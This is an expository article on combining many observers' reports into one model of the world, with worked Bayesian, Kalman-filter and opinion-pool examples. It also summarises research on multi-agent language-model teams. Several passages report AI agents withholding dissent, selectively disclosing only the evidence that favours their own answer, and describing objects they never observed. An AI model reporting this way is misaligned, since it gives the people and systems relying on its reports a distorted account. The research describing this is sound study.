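# Building one model of the world from many observers' reports

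## Many partial observers of one world

Sensor fusion, or data fusion, combines reports from several observers into one estimate of the world. Robots combine data from cameras and radar, seismologists from stations on different continents, and traffic services from road sensors and phones. A team of AI agents faces the same task when it splits a large body of documents among its members. Statisticians study a closely related problem called opinion pooling, and network theorists study closely related problems called distributed hypothesis testing and social learning. In all of these problems, no single observer sees enough, and some reports are wrong.

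Take three lookouts guarding a camp at dusk. They know that a leopard has gone to ground in one of four places: a reed bed, a gully, a thorn thicket or a hollow behind a ridge. One lookout can see the reeds, another the gully, another the thorn. Nobody can see into the hollow, and that is where the leopard is. Each lookout sees an empty patch of ground, which by itself leaves three places open. Put the reports together and only the hollow remains, so the group can place an animal that none of its members has seen. (Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, simulated a similar trio, though there each lookout could place whatever walked into its own third of the horizon.)

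### Beliefs, and how a report changes them

An observer is anything that senses part of the world and reports on it, such as an instrument, a vehicle, a person or an AI agent. The combiner is whoever merges the reports. For the lookouts, the combiner could be an officer in the camp, or each lookout could merge the reports separately after hearing from the other two.

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Before anyone looks, the lookouts might give each hiding place a probability of 25%, which is their prior. Suppose that at dusk, a lookout whose patch contains the leopard spots it 80% of the time, and a lookout whose patch is empty raises a false alarm 10% of the time. The reed watcher's message "nothing there" then has probability 0.2 if the leopard is in the reeds and 0.9 if it is anywhere else. These two numbers are the likelihood, or how probable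 the observation would be under each state. The likelihood expresses the evidence separately from the prior, so people who started from different priors can all use it.

Bayes' rule turns a prior and a likelihood into a posterior, the belief held after taking the observation into account. For two rival states A and B and an observation z, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(A\mid z)}{P(B\mid z)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(z\mid A)}{P(z\mid B)}$$

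or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the rule for many sensors as a prior multiplied by one likelihood per sensor, up to a constant. Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B removes the constant and gives the odds form.

We can work through one update by hand, starting with odds of 1:1 for the reeds against the hollow. The reed watcher reports "nothing there", which has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, so the odds become 2:9. The gully and the thorn stay level with the hollow because this report was equally probable under all three. The odds for the four places are now 2:9:9:9, or 7% for the reeds and 31% for each of the others.

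If the lookouts' errors are independent given the leopard's location, we can multiply in the other two reports the same way. Three reports of an empty patch give odds of 2:2:2:9, which raises the probability that the leopard is in the hollow to 60%. A second round of empty patches, with the old posterior as the new prior, raises it to 87%, and a third to 97%. The reed watcher's reports alone could never raise it above one third, however many there were.

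Some unknowns are quantities rather than places on a list. Suppose a lookout judges distances with a typical error of 20 metres and no bias. The variance, or expected squared error, is 400 square metres, and the precision is one divided by that, 0.0025. Precisions add when errors are independent, so two such lookouts together have a precision of 0.005, which means a variance of 200 square metres and a typical error of about 14 metres. If one lookout were better than the other, the combiner would weight each estimate by its precision, which is called inverse-variance weighting. In engineering, precision can also mean reproducibility. Gammelli and colleagues use the word this way when they discuss sensor performance, and a sensor can be very precise in this sense while being badly wrong.

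An honest report gives what the observer believes or saw, with the observer's real uncertainty. After one look, the reed watcher can honestly report "31% for the hollow" or "I saw nothing, and I miss a leopard one time in five". The second report is more useful to a combiner because it separates the evidence from the prior. A watcher who inflates the 31% to "it is in the hollow" has not reported honestly, even though the leopard is there.

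### When pooling can settle the question

More looking can help if and only if, for every two rival states of the world, at least one observer can tell them apart. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019) call this condition global identifiability in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*. No single observer has to be able to tell all the states apart.

An observer can tell two states apart if the probabilities of what the observer sees differ between them. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With the leopard in the hollow, the reed watcher's divergence between hollow and reeds is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, so a typical look multiplies the odds against the reeds by about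 three. The same watcher's divergence between gully and thorn is zero.

Sundaram and Mitra (2020), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Social Learning in Finite Time*, describe the result as a process of elimination. Over many observations, an observer's belief in every state it can distinguish from the true one shrinks to zero. If its prior was even, the remaining states share the probability equally, which explains the reed watcher's one third. Each observer is left with a list of states it can't rule out, and under global identifiability only the true state is on every list. Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, give a starker example with four states in a two-by-two grid, where one observer can learn only the column and the other only the row. Whichever state is true, neither observer can identify it alone, but together they always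 can.

Losing a single observer can break the condition. If the thorn watcher leaves, nobody else can tell thorn from hollow, and the two stay at even odds forever. Redundancy is the number of observers who could independently confirm or refute the same claim, and for this pair it was one. So *Asynchronous Distributed Hypothesis Testing in the Presence of Crash Failures* (2016) requires a stronger form of identifiability when observers may drop out.

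A less visible way to lose it is to allow for a new possibility, such as that the leopard has left altogether. "Gone" and "in the hollow" predict the same observations for all three lookouts, so no number of reports of empty patches can distinguish them. The 97% above depended on the lookouts' knowing that the leopard was in one of the four places. A combiner with an incomplete list of possibilities will assign more and more probability to whatever it hasn't ruled out.

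Mitra and colleagues show that global identifiability is strictly necessary when the observers' observations are independent given the state and information can travel from every observer to every other. Without that independence, it isn't always necessary. Suppose two observers each see a light that is red or green with equal chance, and the lights always match in one state of the world and always differ in the other. Each observer alone learns nothing about the state and would honestly report a belief of 50%. A combiner who receives both colours knows the state after one look, but could never work it out from the two beliefs alone. Gammelli and colleagues give an example with real sensors, in which a single camera cannot recover the absolute scale of a scene without a motion sensor.

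### Where the reports meet

So it matters what data the observers send, and to whom. The simplest layout sends all the raw data to one centre. According to *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques*, this is optimal in theory if the data are correctly aligned and matched to the right objects and transfer time is negligible. Real systems usually don't meet these conditions, and bandwidth runs short quickly when the observers are cameras. Every observer also needs a dependable link to the centre, and the whole system fails if the centre does.

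Alternatively, observers or local groups can process their own data and send summaries to a centre. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey by Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), describes the common version, in which sensors form clusters and the head of each cluster combines its members' reports before passing them up. This saves long-distance transmissions, which use much of a battery-powered sensor's energy. However, a cluster head's mistake is passed up as the report of the whole cluster, and the centre can no longer see the individual reports behind a summary. In the case of the matching lights, the summary would have left out the only information worth sending. The system also still stops if the top of the hierarchy is lost.

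The remaining layout has no centre. Observers exchange beliefs with their neighbours, and each combines what it receives. If one observer is lost, the others can continue as long as their network stays connected, but they may be unable to distinguish a pair of states that only the lost observer could tell apart. Each message uses few resources, but the total can be large. In a ring of ten observers, each talking only to the two beside it, news from one side takes five rounds to reach the other. At twenty messages a round, that makes a hundred messages, whereas a centre would need only ten reports and ten replies. Information can also return to its source and be mistaken for new evidence.

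Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that no layout is best everywhere. They recommend a centre for small and medium networks with good links, and neighbour-to-neighbour exchange for settings such as battlefield surveillance, where nodes get destroyed. The labels for these layouts vary between papers. Gammelli and colleagues call the layout with summaries and a higher layer "decentralized", while *Decentralized State Estimation In A Dimension-Reduced Linear Regression* (2022) uses that word only for networks with no single point of failure.

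### Five ways a report can mislead

Suppose the leopard is 100 metres away and a lookout reports 130. We can't tell from the number alone what caused the error, and how to correct it depends on the cause.

The error in a report may be noise, which varies unpredictably from one report to the next. Averaging more reports reduces noise. If independent estimates each have a variance of 400 square metres, the average of a hundred has a variance of 4, so its typical error is 2 metres.

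An observer's error may be a bias, which shifts its readings consistently in one direction. If a rangefinder reads 30 metres too long, it will report a distance of 100 metres as 130 every time, and averaging the readings will only make the combiner more confident in 130. One can check the instrument against a known distance, or treat the bias as another unknown and estimate it along with everything else, as Gammelli and colleagues suggest. They also warn that whether an error is noise or bias depends on the surroundings. A sonar's timing errors may scatter evenly in the laboratory but shift in one direction in the field because of certain reflecting materials.

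Overconfidence is a fault in the stated uncertainty, not in the estimate. If the lookout says "130, give or take 5" when the typical error is really 20, the claimed precision is 0.04 instead of 0.0025, and the combiner gives the report sixteen times the weight it deserves. The combiner can correct for this by tracking how accurate each observer's past reports were. An observer is calibrated when its stated uncertainties match how often and how far it is wrong, so that its 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten. If they contain it less often, the combiner can widen them.

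Observers may also copy each other's reports. Suppose two lookouts both report 130, but one only heard it from the other. A combiner who treats the reports as independent will halve the variance to 200, when it is still 400. This error is hard to spot because both lookouts may be honest and well calibrated, and collecting more copied reports makes it worse. The combiner has to trace where the evidence came from or combine the reports cautiously enough to allow for overlap.

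Finally, the lookout may believe the leopard is at 100 metres and say 130 on purpose. A liar can choose the size of the error. If nine lookouts report 100 metres and one reports 10,100, the average is 1,100. A good past record offers limited protection, because a liar can report accurately until it matters. The defences are to cap the influence of any one report, to have other observers who could contradict it, and to reward honesty.

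These remedies can conflict. Disagreement is normal among partial observers, but a combiner designed to guard against lies may discard the report that disagrees with the rest. If the leopard were in the thorn, the combiner could discard the report from the only lookout able to see it.

### Honesty is not accuracy

Lying is the only one of the five faults that is always dishonest. Some people knowingly overstate their certainty, but others are overconfident and believe what they say. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models, distinguishes honesty, which is whether a statement matches the speaker's belief, from accuracy, which is whether the belief matches the truth. A lookout who misses a leopard and reports an empty thicket is honest but inaccurate. If the lookout wrongly believes the thicket is empty and cries "leopard" to get the camp moving, the report is dishonest even though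 it happens to be true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is inaccurate but not lying, because under the definition the benchmark adopts, lying requires believing that the statement is false and intending the listener to accept it.

Honesty and accuracy also differ in how much one can ask for. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that an AI system can hardly make many statements without ever being wrong, whereas a fully honest one may be possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the stronger claim that honesty is always attainable, even for an agent with limited knowledge, because it depends only on what the agent believes. A combiner can therefore reasonably demand honesty from every observer but must allow for error from all of them. It has to address dishonesty and error separately, because better instruments don't stop an observer from lying and rewarding honesty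 doesn't help an observer see more accurately.

The combiner receives only what an observer states, not what the observer believes. This is a familiar problem with people, but it is harder with AI agents because it may be unclear what the agent believes, or whether "belief" is the right word. *The MASK Benchmark* works around this by checking whether a model's answers stay consistent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, stating what the system assesses as false, from incompetence, stating a falsehood it assesses as true. It acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

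## What each observer should send

An honest observer still has to decide what to put in a message. The reed watcher, who has looked once and seen nothing, could send the raw observation, such as a photograph of the reeds. Other options are the likelihood, which is 0.2 for the reeds and 0.9 for each of the other hiding places, and the posterior belief, which is 7% for the reeds and 31% for each of the others.

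### Raw data, likelihoods and posteriors

A photograph preserves the most information, but it only helps someone who can interpret it. The officer in the camp would have to know how often a leopard lying in those reeds doesn't show in a picture. Raw data are also bulky and may reveal things the sender wants to keep private. *Federated Posterior Sharing for Multi-Agent Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Wang, Wu and Imani, 2025) gives size and privacy as reasons for agents to exchange posteriors instead. In its simulations, exchanging posteriors was more accurate than several existing methods, particularly when the agents started from different priors.

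The likelihood here is only four numbers, and the watcher, who knows the reeds, has already interpreted the observation. A posterior is just as short, and someone with no other information can act on it right away, but it has the sender's prior mixed into it.

Multiplying the three lookouts' posteriors does no harm when the prior is even. It gives odds of 2:2:2:9, or 60% for the hollow, the same as multiplying their likelihoods. But suppose everyone in the camp knows that leopards like reeds, and so starts with 50% for the reeds and a sixth for each of the other places, or odds of 3:1:1:1. After three reports of an empty patch, the odds should be 6:2:2:9, which puts the hollow first at 47% and the reeds second at 32%. An officer who multiplies the three posteriors counts the camp's knowledge of leopards three times, so the reeds get a factor of 27 instead of 3. The odds become 54:2:2:9, which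 gives 81% for the reeds even though a lookout has just looked there and seen nothing.

The officer can avoid this by dividing the prior out of each report:

$$\text{pooled odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\prod_i\frac{\text{odds reported by observer }i}{\text{prior odds}}$$

Each fraction is that observer's likelihood ratio. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) note in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that a combiner needs only the prior and the observers' forecasts if the observers share that prior and their observations are independent given the state. Under those conditions, a posterior is as good as a likelihood if the receiver knows the prior and the sender hasn't already included someone else's report.

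### Lookouts who broadcast their beliefs

Friston and colleagues had their three simulated lookouts sit back to back and broadcast their posteriors to one another. A figure walks around them, and each lookout tries to infer which of nine positions the figure occupies, how close it is, and whether it is a friend or a foe. The lookouts can't see motion, and they can tell friend from foe only at close range. Each lookout updates by adding the logarithms of its own prior, the likelihood of what it has just seen, and the posteriors it hears from the others. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the lookouts do the same calculation as the officer but leave out the division.

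The scheme depends on a common model of the world. All three agents use the same list of positions, defined relative to the scene rather than the agent ("position four", not "on my left"), and the same signal for each position. Each message contains a whole probability distribution, so an unsure agent has little influence on the others.

In the episode that Friston and colleagues present, the figure starts in the first agent's view and moves clockwise for eight steps. The third agent doesn't see it until step five. Without communication, this agent stayed uncertain about the figure's position until then, but with communication it had worked out the position by step three from what the first agent broadcast. The first agent had less to gain, and at step three it did slightly worse than it would have alone, apparently because the other two distracted it.

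The agents could also learn from each other's beliefs. Three agents that began with random signals settled on a common vocabulary over 512 episodes, although two neighbouring positions ended up with the same "word". In another simulation, one agent could not at first interpret what it saw. It learned to in about 64 episodes while listening to the other two, but without them it still hadn't learned after 512.

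Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ordinary Bayesian updating, and they liken the result to a "hive mind", because each agent adopts the others' priors along with their evidence. They prevent agents from hearing their own broadcasts, so that no agent counts its own belief twice, but a belief can still return through another agent. What the first agent tells the second becomes part of the second agent's belief, which the first then hears in a later broadcast.

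### Echo chambers and self-doubt

Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, worked out what goes wrong. For two agents, the update rule in simplified notation is

$$\log b=\log p+\log \ell+\underbrace{\log p'+\log \ell'}_{\text{message from the other agent}}+\text{constant}$$

Here $b$ is an agent's new belief, $p$ is its prior and $\ell$ is the likelihood of its latest observation, while $p'$ and $\ell'$ are the other agent's prior and likelihood. If the two priors are the same, the new belief contains $p^2$, although neither agent has learned anything to justify squaring the prior. The new belief becomes the prior for the next round, so the error compounds. Suppose two agents each give 60% to one of two places, which is odds of 3:2, and then see nothing informative. One exchange squares the odds to 9:4, or 69%. A second exchange raises the probability to 84% and a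 third to 96%.

In Çatal and colleagues' simulations, agents search for an object on a network of locations. An agent at the right location sees the object 80% of the time, and an agent anywhere else has a false alarm 20% of the time. In one simulation, two agents start with a slight belief that the object is at one of two particular locations, and they can't move to gather more evidence. They grow more confident anyway, which Çatal and colleagues call an echo chamber.

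In another simulation, four agents start with a strong belief that the object is somewhere it isn't. All four eventually visit that location, see nothing there, and still can't rule it out. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt, because the incoming beliefs outweigh what each agent sees for itself. One unsuccessful look should cut the odds on a location by a factor of four, but if the three other agents each broadcast odds of 10:1 in its favour, their messages multiply the odds by a thousand.

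Observers can fix this by dropping $\log p'$ from the message and sending only the likelihood. The receiver then treats the message as an additional observation. When Çatal and colleagues reran both simulations with this change and the same starting beliefs, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared.

However, when Çatal and colleagues ran pairs of agents from every combination of starting points and object locations, five times each, pairs that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as pairs that shared posteriors. Both did better than pairs that didn't communicate. One possible reason is that the agents typically start from an even prior, and counting an even prior more than once does no harm. A run also counts as a success if either agent finds the object, which even an overconfident pair can do by chance. The case for sharing likelihoods therefore rests mainly on the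 arithmetic, which determines whether anyone can trust the agents' stated confidence.

Even when agents send likelihoods, a receiver can count the same observation twice if they also forward likelihoods they received from each other. The receiver then needs some other way to recognise duplicates.

### Two reports of 50%

There are also cases in which likelihoods leave out everything that matters. The two lights that always match in one state of the world and always differ in the other are such a case, and Arieli and colleagues use the same structure to prove how much a combiner can lose. Suppose the two states are equally probable. The four possible combinations of state and colours then have a probability of one quarter each:

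| First light | Second light | State of the world |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | match |
| green | green | match |
| red | green | differ |
| green | red | differ |

Each colour on each light appears once with each state, so both observers always report 50%. The combiner's best answer is therefore also 50%, which has an expected squared error of one quarter. Someone who saw both colours would have an error of zero.

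Here the observers have to send the colours themselves, and the combiner has to know how the lights are related. Knowing the prior doesn't help, and neither do likelihoods, since red has a probability of one half in both states. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a medical version of the problem, in which two tests complement each other because they detect different subtypes of a disease. A patient who doesn't know how the tests are related can't work out the right probability from the results.

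The lights are awkward because red and green lead to the same belief. If every possible observation led to a different belief, a receiver who knew how the observer reasons could work out the observation from the belief.

### When agreement means accuracy

The agreement theorems are based on working backwards in this way. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) traces them to Robert Aumann, who observed in 1976 that two honest Bayesians can reach agreement about a quantity by taking turns to state their current estimates. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that the amount they have to communicate depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much each of them knows. In one of his protocols, each message says only whether the speaker's estimate is "low", "medium" or "high" compared with that of an imaginary bystander who has heard the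 whole conversation and knows nothing else.

When one of these Bayesians hears another say "high", it works out which observations would have made the speaker say so and rules out the rest, rather than multiplying their posteriors together. To do this, both must start from the same prior and know how each other's possible observations bear on the question. Çatal and colleagues' agents know much less about each other.

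Even then, agreement may not mean that the estimate is accurate. The two people watching the lights agree on 50% before either has spoken. Frongillo and colleagues show that agreement implies accuracy when the observers' signals are substitutes, meaning that learning one signal helps less if you already know the other. The lights are complements, which is the opposite case. Learning one light's colour doesn't improve the estimate of someone who knows neither, but it removes the whole squared error of one quarter for someone who already knows the other colour.

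The exact condition, "rectangle substitutes", requires diminishing returns at the start and also after any partial information about the two signals. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ for the estimate that both signals together would support. Under this condition,

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big]\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-a)^2\big]\le 10\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$$

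and the same holds for $b$. The bound is very loose. To guarantee a typical distance of at most 10 percentage points from $\mu$, $\varepsilon$ has to be one billionth, so the two estimates have to agree to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a worst case, and real conversations may do much better.

The condition itself is a bigger obstacle. It is strict, although Frongillo and colleagues prove that violating it slightly adds only a small error. Checking it also requires knowing how the observers' evidence fits together, which is often what they are trying to find out.

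### Facts that nobody mentions

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) found that AI agents built on language models often have these problems too, even though they can describe their raw observations in ordinary words. The paper's benchmark, HiddenBench, uses a kind of task from social psychology called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one by putting together the facts that only one member has. The agents don't know which of their facts the others lack.

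In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts make West City and East Town look well prepared and include a mudslide on the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out West City. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, the four facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill. As with the lights, an agent that sent only its belief would have nothing useful to send.

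Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents that had all the facts scored 80.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups, 31 points below its own score with all the facts. Human groups had the same difficulty, scoring 38.5% after discussion on three of the tasks, against 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

Larger groups of agents tended to gain less from talking. GPT-4.1 gained 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, though Li and colleagues had only a few tasks at each of these sizes.

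To find out where the process fails, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could reason well from the facts once they were stated. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to consider what the others might know but haven't said, and settle too early on an answer supported by the facts they all have. GPT-4.1 agents that were instructed to share all their information, but not forced to, scored only 46.7% on three tasks.

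Human groups also tend to mention and repeat what several members already know, according to the psychological research that Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Consilience*. Chance could explain part of this. If each of four agents has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it holds, a fact that all four hold has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one holds. The group may then take the repetition as confirmation.

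Li and colleagues also tried a structured protocol that doesn't require full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading answer might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. The protocol changes several things at once, so it's unclear how much of these large gains came from stating facts and how much from questioning the leading answer.

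### Dissent and selective disclosure

Newer models have not made the problem go away. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine language models on hidden-profile tasks and modelled how a group gets stuck. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority sometimes states the majority's answer anyway, at a rate $c$. An agent that does this sometimes adopts the answer privately as well, at a rate $a$. Agents that state their own view and see others disagree may reconsider, and $\gamma$ measures how much more often this moves them towards the right answer than away from it. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the small minority with the right answer by

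$$1+(1-c)\,\gamma-c\,a$$

The minority grows only if $c$ is below $\gamma/(\gamma+a)$. For example, with $\gamma=0.6$ and $a=0.5$, a group can recover from a wrong majority if its members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Discussion helped less as agents withheld more, relative to the threshold for their model. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. Models that reason before they answer withheld less, but they were also quicker to adopt the majority's answer privately, and switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. In a further test on four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, the researchers forced agents never to withhold. This helped only the older GPT-4o mini, since the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. (Mansuri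 and colleagues measure the private answer by asking the agent separately and telling it that nobody will see the reply. They don't claim that this is what the model believes.)

The reasoning models also disclosed facts that supported their own answer and withheld facts that contradicted it. Even if every fact they state is true, the group gets a distorted sample of the evidence. A combiner that assumes the models have nothing further to report will be misled.

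One way around this is to have a controller question the observers. In Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, the agents share their evidence as facts, and each agent also states its probabilities after every message. The controller uses these probabilities to choose who speaks next and what to ask. It may ask the agent that disagrees most to explain why, or the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

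Across 12 models, this method was more accurate than discussion in a fixed order, and it sometimes beat agents that had all the evidence from the start. Babu and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for the controller's choices. The guarantee covers a score for the state of the discussion, which includes uncertainty, repetition and length, but it doesn't cover whether the answer is correct.

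### Two robots describing a house

Agents that talk freely can also add things to the shared model that none of them has observed. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) placed a simulated robot and a simulated humanoid in different rooms of a house and gave them household tasks. Each built its own map of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen, and could describe them to the other in ordinary language.

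With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dialogue cut the rate of duplicated effort, where both agents chose the same action on the same target, from 94% to under 2%. But the agents also completed fewer tasks, 53% instead of 71%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also completed fewer tasks when the agents could talk. Sending a message used up a turn, so Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tried letting agents send messages without using a turn. The Sonnet agents then sent about 13 messages per task instead of 4, many of them near-identical status updates, and completed only 41% of tasks.

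The main problem was the content of the messages. Between 60% and 69% of the objects that the agents mentioned were things neither had seen at that point. The agents invented some of these objects and guessed that they would find others. Dialogue pushed the two agents' maps further apart, but it would have brought them closer together if the unseen objects had been left out. The measure assumes that a listener believes every object it hears about exists, so it may overstate the damage to the maps, though not the drop in completed tasks.

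These models date from 2024, and current ones may well invent fewer objects. Whatever the model, it would help if senders marked each object in a message as seen, heard about or merely expected. The receiver could then count the sightings as evidence, check whether the hearsay came from its own earlier report, and treat the expectations as the sender's prior.

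## Combining reports with independent errors

Even when each observer sends only its own evidence, the combiner has to decide how much weight to give each report. This is easiest when the reports are numbers and the observers' errors are independent.

### Weighting numbers by their precision

Two lookouts with rangefinders measure how far a leopard is along a gully, in metres from a marker post. One reads 10 with a variance of 4, and the other reads 14 with a variance of 1. The combiner gives the first reading a weight of $w$ and the second $1-w$. If neither instrument is biased, no choice of $w$ introduces a bias, so the best $w$ is the one that minimises the variance of the result:

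$$V(w)=4w^2+1\,(1-w)^2$$

The slope of this curve, $8w-2(1-w)$, is zero at $w=0.2$. The combined estimate is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2, with a variance of 0.8. The same calculation for any number of readings $x_i$ with variances $\sigma_i^2$ gives

$$\hat x=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

This is inverse-variance weighting. Here the precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the better instrument gets four times the weight. The plain mean would be 12, with a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the variance of 1 from using the better instrument alone. With inverse-variance weights, adding a poor reading always lowers the variance a little.

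Misstated variances can produce bad weights. Suppose the first lookout claims a variance of 0.25 when the true value is 4. The combiner then gives that reading 80% of the weight and reports 10.8 with a variance of 0.2. The real variance is 0.64 × 4 + 0.04 × 1 = 2.6, about twice that of the plain mean. Equal weights are therefore a sensible choice when nobody can vouch for the variances.

The combined variance also doesn't depend on how far apart the readings are. If they were 10 and 30, the combined estimate would be 26, still with a variance of 0.8. The difference between two such readings has a variance of 5, so they should typically differ by about 2.2 metres. A gap of 4 is unremarkable, but a gap of 20 means something is wrong, and the combiner should find out what before merging the readings.

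### When the leopard moves

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, extends inverse-variance weighting to things that move, such as a leopard. It alternates between a predict step, which moves the old estimate forward in time and makes it less certain, and an update step, which merges that estimate with new reports.

Suppose the leopard walks an average of 2 metres further along the gully each minute, with a variance of 0.2. One minute later, the prediction is 15.2 metres with a variance of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Two new readings then arrive, 16 metres with a variance of 1 and 17 metres with a variance of 2.

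The update is simplest in what engineers call information form. Instead of an estimate and its variance, the filter stores the precision $Y$ and the product $y$ of the precision and the estimate. Each reading $z_i$ then adds its own contribution to both:

$$Y_{\text{new}}=Y+\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y+\sum_i\frac{z_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The prediction supplies $Y=1$ and $y=15.2$. The readings add 1 and 0.5 to the precision $Y$, and 16 and 8.5 to the product $y$. The totals are 2.5 and 39.7, so the new estimate is 39.7/2.5 = 15.88 metres, with a variance of 0.4. The readings can arrive in any order, and a lookout who sends no reading leaves the totals unchanged. Each reading's contribution is a likelihood in compressed form, so the prior enters the sum only once.

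If the filter tracks several quantities, $Y$ becomes a matrix. An observer that measures the combination $H$ of those quantities, with error covariance $R$, adds $H^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}H$ to $Y$ and $H^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}z$ to the product. The filter can therefore combine a report that gives only how far east the leopard is with one that gives only how far north it is.

Prediction is more awkward in this form because movement adds to the variance rather than the precision, so the filter has to convert between the two. Movement also limits how far more readings can reduce the variance. With two such readings every minute, the variance in this example settles at about 0.28, whereas for a leopard asleep in the gully it would shrink towards zero.

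### Three opinion pools

Reports about which of several states is true need a different kind of formula. An opinion pool turns several probability distributions into one, and Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three of them. Write $p_i(s)$ for the probability that observer $i$ gives to state $s$, $p_0(s)$ for the prior the observers share, and $w_i$ for weights that add up to one. The pools are

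$$\text{linear: } \sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\qquad \text{logarithmic: } c\prod_i p_i(s)^{w_i}\qquad \text{multiplicative: } c\;p_0(s)\prod_i\frac{p_i(s)}{p_0(s)}$$

where $c$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The linear pool is an ordinary average, and the logarithmic pool is a geometric one. The multiplicative pool is the calculation that saved the officer from counting the camp's knowledge of leopards three times.

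The choice of how to combine reports can change the result a great deal. Suppose the chance that a leopard is near the camp on any given night is 10%. One lookout finds a fresh print and another hears baboons barking in alarm. Each clue is nine times as probable if a leopard is near than if not, so each lookout goes from odds of 1:9 to even odds and reports 50%. Someone with both clues would multiply 1:9 by nine twice, which gives odds of 9:1, or 90%. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool, and multiplying the two reported odds without dividing out the prior all give 50%.

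The table compares this case with the three lookouts who each saw an empty patch, using equal weights.

| Pool | Two reports of 50%, prior 10% | Three empty patches: probability of the hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 31% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 35% |
| Multiplicative | 90% | 60% |

The multiplicative answers are right because the observations were independent given the state. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that the multiplicative rule is correct in such cases. If both lookouts had been looking at the same print, they would have given the same reports as before, but 50% would have been right and 90% badly overconfident. Combining reports correctly therefore requires some information about where they came from.

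### What singles out each pool

Theorists often choose between pools by listing axioms, the properties a good pool should have. The most natural axiom is unanimity, which requires the pool to return the observers' distribution if they all report the same one. The linear and logarithmic pools satisfy unanimity, but it is a mistake for observers with separate evidence, as the two reports of 50% show. Dietrich and List make the same point with a panel of climate experts who all reach 90% from independent evidence and a much lower prior, and so should be more than 90% sure together.

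When there are more than two states, linear pools are the only pooling rules that satisfy both unanimity and eventwise independence. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the observers give to that event. A committee can then settle one question at a time, and nobody can change an answer by adding or removing other questions.

This has a serious drawback for partial observers, because each observer must have the same weight on every question. The officer might want to trust each lookout most about the patch that lookout can see. But if the officer takes 7% each for the reeds, the gully and the thorn from the lookout watching that patch, and the average of 31% for the hollow, the probabilities add up to only 52%.

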